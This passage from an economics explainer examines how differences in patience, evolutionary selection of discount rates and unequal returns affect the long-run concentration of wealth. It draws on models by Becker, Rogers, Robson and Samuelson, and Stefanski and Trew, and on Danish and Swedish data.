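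The ranking changes when some people's property is safer than others'. A household with a discount rate of 3% and a 2% yearly risk of seizure saves as if its rate were about 5%, so a household with a rate of 4% and a powerful protector will outlast it. Wealth then depends on connections as much as patience. If large fortunes are more likely to attract thieves or greedy officials, the risk works like a progressive tax. With a 6% return on capital, households with discount rates of 3%, 4% and 5% would stop accumulating when their yearly risk reached 3%, 2% and 1%.

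### Shared property

Patience is a disadvantage when people draw on a common stock. In 1980, David Levhari and Leonard Mirman analysed two countries that fish the same waters. Each chooses its catch knowing that the other will take part of whatever it leaves. In a simple version, where the stock grows at a constant rate r and both users have logarithmic utility, each user every year takes a fraction of the stock equal to its own discount rate, however much the other takes.

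Suppose the two owners from the earlier example, with discount rates of 1% and 3%, put their £2 million into a common pool that grows at 5% a year before withdrawals. Together they withdraw 4% of the pool each year, so it grows at only 1%.

| | Separate property | Common pool |
|---|---|---|
| Patient user's consumption, first year | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| Impatient user's consumption, first year | £30,000 | £60,000 |
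| Patient user's consumption after 110 years | £810,000 | £60,000 |
| Impatient user's consumption after 110 years | £270,000 | £180,000 |
| Total capital after 110 years | £90 million | £6 million |

In the pool, the impatient user consumes three times as much as the patient one every year. Both users can draw on whatever the patient user leaves. By the end, even the impatient user would consume more under separate property than from the pool.

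The patient user is at a disadvantage only if the resource stops growing once someone takes it into private ownership, as with fish that can breed only in the sea. If either user could withdraw money from the pool and invest it privately at 5%, both would want to empty the pool immediately. They would then be separate owners again, and the patient one's capital would begin to grow faster than the other's, starting from whatever it had taken.

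In Alcalá and colleagues' model, two people pool their capital and each receives a fixed share of the output, regardless of who did the saving. Someone with a 60% share gets 60p of every extra pound that their saving produces. Both remain part-owners, but they build up less capital together than either would alone. They build up even less if each can respond to what the other does than if both commit to a plan at the start.

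Voting can limit the use of a resource without letting the most patient gain control of it by saving, because everyone has one vote regardless of wealth. Borissov and Pakhnin compared two ways of managing an exhaustible resource such as oil. Under private ownership, the discount rate of the most patient determines the economy's long-run growth. If the public owns the resource and votes on how fast to extract it, the median voter's discount rate determines growth instead. When the most patient are a minority, the economy uses up the resource faster under voting.

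### Which forces last

Capital stays spread among owners only if some force gets stronger as a fortune grows, or if people whose wealth doesn't reflect their own patience keep arriving. Forces that reduce every fortune at the same rate can at most delay concentration or change which household ends up owning most capital.

| Force | Effect on ownership in the long run |
|---|---|
| Flat tax on income from capital | Only the most patient own capital; the tax delays this if people save by habit |
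| Progressive tax with brackets that don't rise with incomes | Ownership is spread out until everyone pays the top rate |
| Present bias | One winner, though perhaps not the one with the lowest discount rate |
| Progressive tax tied to average income | Lasting spread, ranked by patience, if the top rate is high enough |
| A few large owners who allow for their effect on r | Lasting spread, ranked by patience |
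| Heirs who draw their patience afresh | Lasting spread, with families rising and falling |
| Newcomers without capital | Lasting spread only among those with discount rates close to the lowest |
| Impatience that rises with wealth, or wealth valued for itself | Lasting spread |
| Common pool | No private owners; the least patient consume most |

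## How reproduction selects time preference

Selection through reproduction favours a particular discount rate, usually above zero. Parents can be too patient, because a family that keeps putting off having children falls behind families that have them early. Selection through ownership of private capital instead favours the lowest discount rate available, because whoever spends least gains on everyone else.

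### Births as loans

Ronald Fisher, a statistician and biologist unrelated to Irving Fisher, compared births with loans in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In his comparison, a newborn borrows a life and repays it by having children. He asked at what interest rate the expected repayments would be worth exactly as much as the loan. That rate, m, solves

1 = sum over all ages of (chance of living to that age × births at that age) / (1 + m)^age,

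where each parent gets credit for half of each child. A population with these births and deaths eventually grows at the same rate m. For Australian women around 1911, m was 1.23% a year. Fisher remarked that even thinly populated countries did not seem to grow as fast as money earned interest.

Later births count for less because children born earlier start having children sooner. Suppose every woman in one lineage has two daughters at age 20, every woman in another has three at age 40, and nobody dies young. After 120 years, the first lineage has 64 newborn girls and the second has 27. The first lineage grows by about 3.5% a year, doubling every 20 years, so at that growth rate a birth 20 years later counts half as much, and three late daughters count only as much as one and a half early ones.

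A woman who discounted later births at less than 2% a year would choose the three late daughters, and her lineage would grow more slowly than others. But too much impatience can also slow a lineage's growth. Given a choice between one daughter at 15 and two at 20, a woman with a discount rate above 14% would choose the one, and her lineage would never grow.

The risk of death is another reason to have children early. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year and 2% of adults die each year. A child promised in 20 years will arrive only if the parent is still alive, which has a probability of about 0.67. The population will also be larger by then, so one child will make up a smaller part of it and will count for only 0.82 of a child born now. Multiplying the two gives 0.55. Over t years, the general formula is

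value of a later birth = e^(−(population growth + death rate) × t).

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive this rule for a population whose members can reproduce at many ages. They also point out that a change in the death rate doesn't alter the discount rate if it is the same at every age. Suppose disease starts killing half of each lineage every 20 years. The first lineage now only replaces itself, so its growth rate falls from 3.5% to zero while its death rate rises from zero to 3.5%. The two rates still add up to 3.5%, and having two daughters early is still better than having three late.

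People usually choose when to eat, work and rest, rather than between births at different dates. Robson and Samuelson assume that natural selection gave people preferences over such goods because these affected how many children they had. If a person's fertility at each age depends mainly on what they consume at that age, they will discount the benefits of consumption at the same rate as births.

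Selection through reproduction differs from selection through capital ownership because capital keeps earning while its owner waits to spend it, but a child who hasn't been born can't reproduce. Selection favors delaying parenthood only if the delay increases the eventual number of children faster than the lineage could otherwise have grown. An owner's share of the capital rises however long the owner waits.

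### Saving for the next generation

Economists first applied this reasoning to saving between generations. Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) found that selection favours people who act as if they valued the wellbeing per head of every later generation as much as that of their own. These people follow the golden rule of saving, which keeps consumption per head at the highest level that can be sustained permanently.

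By this rule, the households in the 100-household economy described earlier save too little to reach the highest possible consumption, because the interest rate is 3% and the population is constant. If they kept saving until r fell to zero, average consumption would eventually be about 6% higher. If they saved enough to push r down to −1%, consumption would be about 2% below its peak, because replacing worn-out capital would take so much of their output.

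If the population is growing, each generation also has to provide capital for its extra members. The golden rule is then to save until r equals the population's growth rate. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that this makes the selected discount rate equal to long-run population growth. Hansson and Stuart looked at European populations since 1500 and concluded that the discount rate should lie between zero and a few per cent a year.

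The result depends on the assumption that lineages with higher consumption per head grow faster. In the model, a family that reinvested everything would have nothing to live on and would leave no descendants. But when the population is constant, the selected discount rate between generations is zero, so the selected agents are about as patient as any in the earlier models.

Collins notes that rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. Using population growth since 1500 also assumes that preferences can evolve within a few centuries. Hansson and Stuart suggested that harsh environments select more strongly for saving, which might explain why regions with cold winters were the first to escape subsistence living. Collins points out that this argument predicts low population density in such places, yet many are now densely populated, so the preferences would have to date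 from early settlement and have changed little since.

### A parent's half share

*Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994) added sexual reproduction, in which a child inherits half of each parent's genes rather than all of one parent's. Suppose a rare gene makes a mother save for her two children. She can't tell which of them carries the gene, and on average only one does, so half of what she saves benefits a child without it. The paper found that the gene spreads only if her savings at least double before the children receive them.

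Rogers had to find a case in which nothing else affected the comparison. Food is worth more to somebody with many fertile years ahead than to somebody with few, so he compared a mother with her daughter at the same age. Suppose a mother of 25 gives something up so that her daughter can have more when she is 25. Both have the same expected number of future children at that age, so only the half relatedness and population growth matter:

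growth of the savings × ½ × discount for population growth = 1.

With no population growth, savings must double in one generation, which requires an interest rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, per generation. That is 2.3% a year if a generation lasts 30 years and 2% if it lasts 35. Rogers concluded that the long-run real interest rate should be about 2% a year, close to what safe investments have often paid. The argument works even if our ancestors had no credit markets, because Rogers supposed that preferences could have evolved long before such markets existed and that people then brought these preferences to them.

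Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accepted the biological approach but showed that Rogers's number doesn't follow from it. One problem is that mothers have daughters at different ages. A woman who gives birth at 20 can save for 20 years to help her daughter at the same age, while one who gives birth at 30 has to save for 30 years. Savings double in 20 years at an interest rate of 3.5% and in 30 years at 2.3%, so no single rate satisfies Rogers's condition for both women.

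Suppose the market rate is 3%. Over 20 years, savings grow by a factor of only 1.8, so selection disfavors the gene for making this transfer. Over 30 years, they grow by a factor of 2.4, so a mother should save more. She can't balance the two sides in the usual way, by saving until she values her own consumption more than the extra consumption for her daughter, because the daughter will be in the same position at the same age and will make the same sacrifice for her own daughter. Transfers of this kind therefore tend to be either zero or as large as possible, and Rogers's equation describes only the borderline between these cases.

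Robson and Szentes showed this with an imaginary species that lives at most three years. Adults have food to spare only at age two, and they save some of it for their newborn offspring, who eat it at age one. The rate at which they trade their own survival for their offspring's depends on how food affects survival at each age, and is generally not two. If parents can also save food for an offspring to receive on reaching the parent's present age, they save none for this purpose as long as the interest rate is below a certain level.

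Rogers also valued every child of a given age equally, although a child who inherits more has better prospects and should count for more. In the example, his valuation makes parents save too little. He left out the chance that a child will die before receiving the gift, too. The fact that parents are related to their children by one half still affects how they should save, but the theory no longer predicts a particular interest rate, so its agreement with historical rates of about 2% isn't good evidence for it.

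### Disasters that strike everyone

The basic formula seems to predict more patience than economists have found in people. Data from hunter-gatherers suggest yearly death rates of 1% for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds, and over two million years the human population hardly grew on average. With these figures, the formula implies evolved discount rates of about 1 to 4% a year. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of present-day people's discount rates as high as 12 to 20% a year.

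Robson and Samuelson's explanation is that many deaths were not independent. In a drought or an epidemic, parents and children die together, so having children early does not protect a lineage. But the survivors multiply in the good years, when an early birth is worth much more than a late one.

Suppose 2% of people die in an ordinary year, and about once a century a disaster kills nine-tenths of the population. To stay the same size in the long run, the population must grow by 2.3% in each ordinary year. The selected discount rate is the sum of the growth and death rates in ordinary years, which is 4.3%. This is higher than the sum of long-run growth, which is zero, and the average death rate, which is about 2.9% with disasters included.

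This holds only if the disasters affect all ages equally. Such disasters reduce average growth but don't change the relative value of early and late births. Some present-day hunter-gatherer groups grow by more than 2% a year, which fits a history of steady growth interrupted by crashes. Their growth might also mean that these groups are a poor guide to the past, as the anthropologists who collected the data acknowledged.

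The mechanism can explain only part of the gap. With an ordinary death rate of 2%, a discount rate of 12% would require the population to grow by 10% in every ordinary year and disasters to kill nine-tenths of it about every 23 years. Human populations don't reproduce that fast, and even growth of 4% a year, which is extremely high, would give a discount rate of only about 6%. Some of the remaining gap may come from how researchers measure impatience, since people's choices between sums of money also reflect their access to credit.

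### Patience at different ages

All these models treat adults of different ages alike, or nearly so, but the reasons for discounting change over a lifetime. Rogers concluded that young adults should discount the future faster than older adults. Robson and Samuelson expect high discount rates in young children and old people, because both have high death rates. They add that old people can help their descendants by passing on resources, which may make them more patient than their life expectancy would suggest.

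A growing child also has a reason for impatience unrelated to death or population growth. If an extra meal this year makes a child strong enough to gather 1.1 extra meals next year, selection should favour a child who would give up 1.1 meals next year for one now. This reason disappears when the child stops growing, so a single evolved discount rate is at best an average over a life.

Disasters can also make discount rates change with age. Robson and Samuelson find that if disasters affect some ages more than others, and the shocks at different ages are about equally variable, people's discount rates fall as they get older. This resembles present bias, but it doesn't lead people to abandon their plans, because the discount rate depends on age and not on how close the reward is. A person of 20 who plans to be patient at 40 will be patient at 40. If the disasters affect only newborns, and affect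 them differently depending on their parents' age, discount rates rise with age instead.

Some evidence suggests that death rates affect when people have children. Robson and Samuelson cite a study in which women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher death rates tended to have children earlier. But these women could have been responding to the dangers around them, so the study doesn't show that they inherited different degrees of patience.

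### When patient parents have more children

In *Selection, patience, and the interest rate*, Stefanski and Trew (2024) combine selection through ownership with selection through reproduction. They argue that patient people have gradually become more common because they have more children, and that this accounts for much of the fall in interest rates since the Middle Ages.

Stefanski and Trew's argument requires that people differ in patience, that children resemble their parents in this respect, and that patient people have more children. Their 2023 working paper cites studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families in which parents passed on their patience. It also finds that Germans who call themselves patient have more children, even after allowing for age, income and other differences. The causation could run the other way, since having children might make people more patient.

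In the model, each household divides its income among its own consumption, raising children, and buying land to leave to them. Both children and land pay off later, so patient households want more of both. Suppose one family line has a discount rate of 5% and another 6%. The first grows by about 27% relative to the second in each 25-year generation, and after 700 years it has grown about 760 times as much.

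Two childless landowners with logarithmic utility would diverge at the same speed. In Stefanski and Trew's model, however, a patient family's population and total consumption grow at the same pace relative to other families, so the family gains members while the gap in consumption per person stays constant.

In Stefanski and Trew's model, the most patient family line eventually makes up almost the whole population, much as the most patient agent ends up owning most capital in the models of ownership. In the earlier evolutionary models, by contrast, a lineage could be too patient. Stefanski and Trew allow only discount rates above about 2.3% a year, because the family's planning problem may not have a proper solution at lower rates. Their model therefore doesn't show whether an even more patient family would outgrow the rest.

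### The long fall in interest rates

The economic historian Paul Schmelzing estimates that the real interest rate on the safest government debt fell from 11 or 12% in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3% today. The return on English farmland fell from about 10% to 1 or 2%. Economic growth can't explain these declines, because growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have raised interest rates.

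Stefanski and Trew start their model in 1300 with 10,000 family lines. There are no measurements of patience from 1300, so they fit the model to data from around 2000 and work backwards. They take the spread of discount rates from experiments in Denmark and the Global Preference Survey, and the average from the long-run return on shares around the world, which an earlier version of the paper put at 6.3% a year. By their formulas, average patience in 1300 corresponded to a discount rate of about 14% a year, compared with about 6% in 2000.

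To isolate the effect of selection, this model is compared with one in which everyone is equally patient. The comparison covers three versions: a simple one with a fixed amount of land, one with machines and economic growth, and one in which longer lives also make people save more.

| How the fall is measured, 1325–2000 | Fall in the data (percentage points) | Fall due to selection in the three versions | Share of the fall |
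|---|---|---|---|
| First observation minus last | 6.8 | 6.6–7.7 | 97–113% |
| Trend line through all observations | 10.9 | 6.4–7.3 | 59–67% |
| Highest observation minus lowest | 13.7 | 7.4–9.2 | 54–67% |

Selection's share can exceed 100% because selection also had to offset the rise in interest rates that faster growth would otherwise have caused. The trend line is probably the best of the three measures, since the others depend on only two observations. By that measure, selection explains about three-fifths to two-thirds of the fall.

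These shares depend heavily on an assumption about how much discount rates varied in 1300. In the model, average patience rises fastest when discount rates differ most. Today the standard deviation of discount rates is only about half a percentage point. If it had always been that small, selection would have lowered the average rate by about two percentage points in 700 years. The model produces a much larger fall because it implies that the spread in 1300 was about three and a half times as wide. This wider spread follows from the shape that Stefanski and Trew chose for the distribution. Modern surveys can't confirm it, because the most impatient families of 1300 would have almost no living descendants.

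Imperfect inheritance could speed up or slow selection. Stefanski and Trew let some children be slightly more or less patient than their parents, with equal probability. This speeds up selection because the unusually patient children's descendants multiply quickly, while the unusually impatient children's descendants soon become too small a group to matter much. But selection would be slower if children tended to be closer to the average than their parents. If they inherited only half of their parents' difference from the average, each generation's gain in patience would be about half as large. The studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families don't establish how strong this tendency is.

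Stefanski and Trew consider several rival explanations for the fall:

- **Longer lives.** People who expect to live longer save more, but life expectancy hardly changed before the nineteenth century. It accounts for less than half a point of the fall.
- **Rising wealth.** Wealth might make people more patient, but interest rates fell for centuries before most people became much richer.
- **Teaching patience.** Parents may teach their children to be patient when it suits the family's occupation. This can change preferences within two or three generations, so it could have worked alongside a slower process of selection.
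- **Changes in risk.** Stefanski and Trew argue that the evidence on long-run changes in risk doesn't match the pattern of falling rates.

Risk seems to be the strongest of these rival explanations. Schmelzing's series follows the debt of whichever state was the safest borrower at the time, from Venice and Genoa to the United States, and none of this debt defaulted. But someone lending to Venice in 1350 couldn't have known that, so part of the high medieval interest rate may have compensated lenders for dangers that never materialised. As property became more secure, people would also have saved more even if they were no more patient than their ancestors.

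Stefanski and Trew's model roughly reproduces the gradual rise in British investment up to about 1800, a trend they did not use to fit the model, but more secure property would also have raised investment. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer men left more surviving children, as the model predicts. The economic historian Gregory Clark attributes this to wealth itself, which helped children survive. If people were rich mainly through luck or inheritance, their larger families would have done little to spread patience.

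### Exact copies

Half relatedness stops mattering when descendants are exact copies of their parents, as bacteria nearly are and software can be. Rogers's condition for saving towards a descendant who will be the same age as the parent is now then becomes

required interest rate = population growth + ln(1/relatedness) / years between parent and descendant.

The second term is 2.3% a year for a child born when its parent is 30, because relatedness is a half, and zero for an exact copy, because relatedness is one. If the population is constant, any positive return makes saving for a copy worthwhile. The economist Robin Hanson drew this conclusion in a 1997 mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*. He expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to prevail as people found other ways to exchange information, leading to a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians".

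Exact copying also removes one of Robson and Szentes's objections. Mothers aged 20 and 30 needed different interest rates because half relatedness imposed the same loss over periods of different lengths. Exact copies involve no such loss, so both parents need the same rate. The objection about unequal inheritances remains, because a copy that inherits more resources can still leave more descendants.

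A parent's own death also matters less if an exact copy inherits the savings, because the lineage then loses nothing. A person who dies before spending their savings can leave them to a child, but the child shares only half of their genes. In the example of the child promised in 20 years, the 2% death rate would give a parent with an exact copy no reason to spend savings early, though it would still be a reason to make copies early.

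Population growth can affect time preference far more when agents copy themselves than when they have children. If a population of copies doubles every month, a copy made a month from now is worth half as much as one made today. While there is room to expand, selection would favour lineages that copy themselves as fast as possible, and their use of resources would look extremely impatient.

When a population has no room left to grow, the discount rate that selection favours depends on why growth stopped. If copies keep multiplying but most soon die, the death rate replaces the growth rate in the formula, and selection still favours impatience. If copies last a long time and are made only to replace those lost, growth and death rates are both low, so the selected discount rate is close to zero. Hanson's forecast fits the second case better.

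Copies may also share weaknesses. If one flaw would destroy a parent and all its copies at once, copying sooner offers no protection, just as having children early doesn't help in a disaster that kills all ages alike. A risk that threatens each copy separately does favour copying early, because some copies will probably survive.

When copies cost capital to make and run, copying is an investment. A lineage that spends its income on things that produce neither capital nor copies falls behind one that reinvests, in both population and wealth. A lineage that spends little can still fall behind if it holds on to capital when copying would earn more.

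## Whether patient people own more wealth

If the models of ownership are right, patient people should be richer than impatient people long before they own everything. In Denmark, patient people are modestly richer. It is harder to tell how much of today's inequality comes from differences in patience, because wealth can become just as concentrated when everyone is equally patient.

### An experiment in Denmark

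In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) measured the patience of 3,620 Danes and looked up their wealth in official records. The participants were in their thirties or early forties and had lived in Copenhagen when they were seven. Danish banks and pension companies report people's assets and debts directly to the state, so the study didn't rely on participants' estimates of their own wealth.

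In the online experiment, each participant had ten blocks of points, which they could exchange for money in eight weeks. They could delay any number of blocks for another eight weeks and earn between 5% and 25% interest. They made five such choices, and their patience score was the average share of blocks they delayed. The whole session, including other tasks, paid about $38 on average.

People who delayed everything ranked 11.4 percentiles higher in wealth, among Danes their age in the sample, than people who delayed nothing. The gap was DKK 215,000 (about $33,000), a little under half the median person's wealth. The most patient third ranked about 7 percentiles above the least patient third, and a random person from the most patient third would be richer than a random person from the least patient third about 57% of the time. Education separates rich from poor about as well as patience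 does. Parents' wealth does so twice as well, and a random person with rich parents would be richer than a random person with poor parents about 65% of the time.

Patience by itself accounts for only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank. The true figure is probably higher, because five choices over small sums measure patience only roughly.

Patient people may be richer for reasons other than saving. In this sample they earned less than others at 18 but more at 40, mainly because they had stayed in education longer. When Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 variables, including people's education, income, school grades, parents' wealth and their own wealth at 18, the wealth gap fell from 11.4 percentiles to 8.5. They call this "suggestive" evidence that saving explains the link, because people could still differ in ways the records don't show.

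In Becker's model, impatient households end up with no capital whether their discount rate is 4% or 30%, so patience should make no difference among people who have already run out of savings. The Danish data fit this prediction. Patience had no detectable relation to wealth among people with less than a month's income in cash and similar assets, while among the others, the wealth gap between more and less patient people was 11.1 percentiles. The comparison is imperfect, though, because sorting people by their savings in 2014 also sorts them by much of their wealth in 2015.

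The experiment ranks people by patience but doesn't show their actual discount rates. Taken literally, their choices imply an average rate of 39 to 51% a year. An owner with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 40% would spend 40% of their wealth every year, which few people do. Each percentage point on the measured rate went with only about DKK 700 to 900 less wealth. A gap of two points eventually gives one owner nearly everything in the earlier examples, but here it would go with a difference of roughly $250.

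### Whether wealth makes people patient

Irving Fisher thought that poverty makes people impatient, and an experiment on a single date can't rule this out, because somebody with an overdue bill may take the early payment even if they are patient. Epper and colleagues found that the wealth gap between patient and impatient people was about the same in every year from 2001 to 2015, so a recent financial shock can't explain it. But growing up in a secure family might make someone both patient and wealthy for life.

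An older survey provides better evidence because people answered it 28 years before their wealth was measured, so that wealth can't have caused their answers. In 1973, interviewers asked 2,548 Danes aged about 18 to 21 to choose between three jobs. One paid an average salary from the start, one paid little for two years and a high salary later, and one paid very little for four years and a very high salary after that. In 2001, the people who had chosen the longest wait ranked 7.7 percentiles higher in wealth than those who had chosen the steady salary.

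After allowing for education, income and wealth in 1983, the gap was 3.2 percentiles. This may be too low, because patient people had already had ten years to save by 1983. But parents' wealth could make it too high, since it's easier to accept four years of very low pay if your parents can help with the rent. The 1973 survey measured patience before wealth, but its results can't be adjusted for parents' wealth because Danish records don't identify most parents of people born before 1960. The 2015 experiment allows for parents' wealth but measured patience after wealth. The University of Copenhagen's research summary, *Patient people are wealthier* (2019), calls the relationship causal, which neither dataset can establish.

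### Discount rates inferred from saving

In *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (2021), Calvet, Campbell and colleagues asked which discount rates would explain how Swedish households actually saved. Their study, revised in 2025 and published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2026, covers 298,646 households between 1999 and 2007.

The researchers sorted the households into 4,264 groups with similar education, job risk, age, starting wealth and investments. For each group they simulated a model of saving in middle age under 2,760 combinations of preferences, and kept the combination whose results best matched the group's wealth and the share it held in risky assets.

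The median discount rate was 4.1% a year. A quarter of households had rates of about 2% or less, and a quarter had rates of 6.2% or more. At least a tenth had a rate of 22%, which seems to be the highest the search allowed. These differences are large enough for selection through ownership to work within a lifetime. With logarithmic utility, an owner with a rate of 2% who starts with the same wealth as an owner with a rate of 6.2% would own 90% of their combined wealth after 53 years.

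But the households also differed in how readily they shift consumption between dates. When the interest rate rises by one point, a household at the 25th percentile of this readiness raises its consumption growth by 0.2 points, and one at the 75th percentile raises it by 2.5 points. With standard utility, these responses correspond to curvatures (γ) of 5 and 0.4. At 2% economic growth, this difference in curvature adds 9.2 points to the first household's survival index, while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of discount rates adds only 4.2. The most patient Swedish households would therefore not necessarily own the most in the long run. This comparison is rough because readiness to shift consumption is the hardest of the preferences to estimate.

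In the Swedish data, households with high estimated discount rates began with less wealth relative to their income (a correlation of −0.38). This is much weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because Calvet and colleagues estimated the rates from wealth. If a household has little saved at 40 and then saves slowly, the model can explain this only by the household's preferences, even if the real cause was a divorce or a failed business. The estimates also depend on modelling choices. In a September 2023 version, Calvet and colleagues put the median discount rate at 3.15%.

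### How much difference the models need

Economists have also asked how far apart discount rates must be for a model to reproduce the inequality we observe. In 1998, Krusell and Smith gave 80% of the households in their model a discount factor (the weight a household puts on wellbeing one quarter later) of 0.9894, 10% a factor of 0.9858 and 10% a factor of 0.9930. These correspond to discount rates of about 4.4%, 5.9% and 2.8% a year. A household kept an unusually high or low rate for 50 years on average.

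These small differences in patience made wealth much more concentrated. With equal patience, the richest 1% of households owned 3% of the wealth and the richest 20% owned 35%. With the three discount rates, the richest 1% owned 24% and the richest 20% owned 88%. The model was meant to match the American figures of 30% and 79%.

Hendricks's *How important is discount rate heterogeneity for wealth inequality?* (2007) found a much smaller effect in a model where people grow old and retire. Unequal patience raised the Gini coefficient of wealth by about 0.07 and the richest 1%'s share by about four percentage points, but that share was still more than ten points too low. A 2005 version of the paper gives more detail.

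| Model | Gini, equal patience | Gini, unequal patience | Share of richest 1%, equal patience | Share of richest 1%, unequal patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and Smith | 0.25 | 0.82 | 3% | 24% |
| Hendricks, no bequests | 0.70 | 0.77 | 10% | 14% |
| Hendricks, parents value their children's wellbeing as their own | 0.70 | 0.82 | 9% | 23% |

The models differ mainly in people's other reasons for saving. Households in Krusell and Smith's model never retire and lose their jobs only briefly, so they have little reason to save. They hold a realistic amount of capital only if the interest rate is very close to the usual discount rate. A slightly more patient household then has a discount rate below the interest rate, so it keeps accumulating wealth for decades.

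In Hendricks's model, people save for old age and against lasting falls in their earnings. They would save too much if they were not fairly impatient. In the version with caring parents, the interest rate is 4%, and the discount rate is 5.8% when everyone is equally patient. Hendricks first tried a spread of 0.3% on either side of the usual discount factor. Even the most patient people then had a discount rate of 5.5%, well above the interest rate, and inequality hardly changed.

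This spread was narrower than Krusell and Smith's because Hendricks applied roughly their quarterly gap to a whole year. But even a gap ten times as wide, about twice Krusell and Smith's, raised the Gini coefficient by only 0.01 or 0.02 when parents didn't plan to leave bequests. When parents cared about their children, the coefficient rose by 0.08, because some families now had discount rates as low as 2.2% and built up estates over several generations.

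For the results in the table, Hendricks chose the spread of discount rates that best matched how wealth inequality changes with age in an American survey. Without bequests, the rates ran from about −2% to 11%, and the model still couldn't produce the largest fortunes. The version with caring parents came close, but only if patience ran in families. The table assumes that half of children inherit their parents' discount rate and the rest draw one at random. If nine-tenths inherit it, unequal patience raises the share of the richest 1% by 29 points instead of 13. Hendricks said there was no reliable evidence on how strongly children inherit patience, so we can't tell from the models which figure is closer to the truth.

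### The largest fortunes

Very large fortunes are more common than the distribution of incomes would suggest. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (Stachurski and Toda, 2019) cites estimates that the share of people with wealth above a high level x is roughly proportional to 1/x^1.5. For income, the exponent is between 2 and 3. Fortunes ten times as large are therefore about 32 times as rare, while incomes ten times as large are 100 to 1,000 times as rare.

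Stachurski and Toda proved that a standard kind of model can't produce this difference. In these models, people live forever, have unpredictable earnings and constant discount rates, and earn a safe return on their savings. Because people save against bad years, the interest rate settles below everyone's discount rate. Very rich people then spend more than their interest and get steadily poorer unless they earn a great deal. As a result, wealth is no more concentrated at the very top than earnings are.

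The theorem also covers populations in which people have different discount rates, as long as each person's rate stays the same. The most patient people can still collectively own most of the capital, as in Becker's model, but only their earnings can make a few of them vastly richer than the other most patient people.

To get a realistic number of huge fortunes, a model has to include risky returns, discount rates that change (as in Krusell and Smith's), or births and deaths. If people with different discount rates are born and die, Stachurski and Toda's exponent is approximately

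γ × death rate / (r − lowest discount rate).

With logarithmic utility and a 2% death rate, the most patient need a discount rate about 1.3 points below r to produce the observed Pareto exponent of 1.5. That gap is quite plausible, but it makes their wealth grow by only about 1.3% a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 340 years. People in the model face the same risk of death at every age, and one in a thousand lives that long. We could interpret these long lives as family lines, but patience can't explain how a founder becomes a billionaire in a single career.

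### Concentration among equally patient people

Wealth grows much faster at high rates of return. An owner who starts with £1 million and spends nothing needs about 140 years to reach £1 billion at 5% a year, but less than 40 years at 20%.

People may earn a higher return on their wealth just because they are already rich. *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) models households that have identical preferences and abilities and differ only in starting wealth. Each can work for a wage or spend time managing its capital, which raises the return. If full-time management adds five percentage points to the return, it earns an extra $50 million a year for someone with a billion dollars and $500 for someone with $10,000. In the model, the rich therefore manage their capital and the poor take jobs.

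Suppose everyone has a discount rate of 3%, and capital earns 3% if its owner manages it and 2% if not. Rich households manage their capital and keep it, while poor households don't manage theirs and sell it. In the long run, a small minority owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages, as in Ramsey's conjecture. An economist who inferred discount rates from saving, and assumed that everyone earned the same return, would conclude that the workers were impatient.

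Best and Dogra also found that wealth ends up more concentrated if management becomes less rewarding. When managing capital adds five percentage points to the return, giving up a £30,000 wage to do it pays off for anyone with more than £600,000. When it adds half a point, the threshold rises to £6 million, so fewer and richer owners hold the capital. They suggest that cheap index funds, which bring ordinary savers' returns closer to those of the rich, might therefore increase inequality in the long run.

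There is good evidence that the rich earn higher returns. Best and Dogra report that wealthier Norwegians do so even within the same type of asset. In Sweden the rich also earn higher returns, but mostly because they take more risk. *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality* adds that in both countries, the household-specific part of returns varies more among the wealthy, which leaves more room for luck.

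Even moderate luck can outweigh patience over a lifetime. If equally patient households earn returns that typically vary by 15 percentage points from year to year, independently of one another, then after 40 years a household at the edge of the luckiest sixth is nearly seven times as rich as one at the edge of the unluckiest sixth. With logarithmic utility, a two-percentage-point gap in discount rates makes a patient owner only 2.2 times as rich as an impatient one over the same period.

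Starting a business combines high returns with a lot of luck. Calvet and colleagues note that private businesses are an important part of the wealth of the richest Swedes, but they leave them out because they are hard to value, so we can learn little from their estimates about the largest fortunes. Stachurski and Toda point out that some well-known models of entrepreneurship produce too few huge fortunes, because a business in these models can grow only to a certain size and the owner has to put any further wealth into safe assets.

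The Danish comparison with parents' wealth shows that inheritance matters a good deal for a person's wealth rank. But in Hendricks's 2005 calculations, allowing bequests changed the Gini coefficient by only 0.01 when everyone was equally patient. Bequests made a large difference when patient parents had patient children, so inheritance may matter partly because it lets the effects of patience accumulate across generations.

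Finally, the rich can gain without saving more or choosing better investments. When the interest rate falls from 4% to 2%, a payment due in 30 years becomes 79% more valuable, while a bank deposit keeps the same value. The effect on inequality depends on who owns the assets whose prices rise. *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates* examines whether falling rates have made financial wealth more unequal in this way.

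These explanations can all be true at once, so a model that matches the distribution of wealth using patience alone is weak evidence that patience explains that distribution. The Danish results are more useful because they compare wealth with a separate measure of patience.

### From a snapshot to the long run

Judging by the data, patience probably raises people's wealth during their lives, but by much less than the theory predicts for the very long run. Such a link would also appear in Ramsey's society where nobody cares about heirs, even though no class ever takes over the capital there.

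A survey from a single year can't show whether patient people's share of wealth is still growing. In the example of two owners with discount rates of 1% and 3%, the patient one has 60% of the wealth after 20 years and will later have 99%. Under a progressive tax, a patient owner might hold 60% permanently. A survey in year 20 would find the same split in both economies.

The outcome in Becker's model also depends on the most patient household, which a sample of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss. The Danish experiment couldn't have identified it anyway, because 19% of the participants delayed every payment and got the same top score. Some of them may have discount rates of 1% and others 10%, and over a few centuries that difference would determine which of their families owned the capital.

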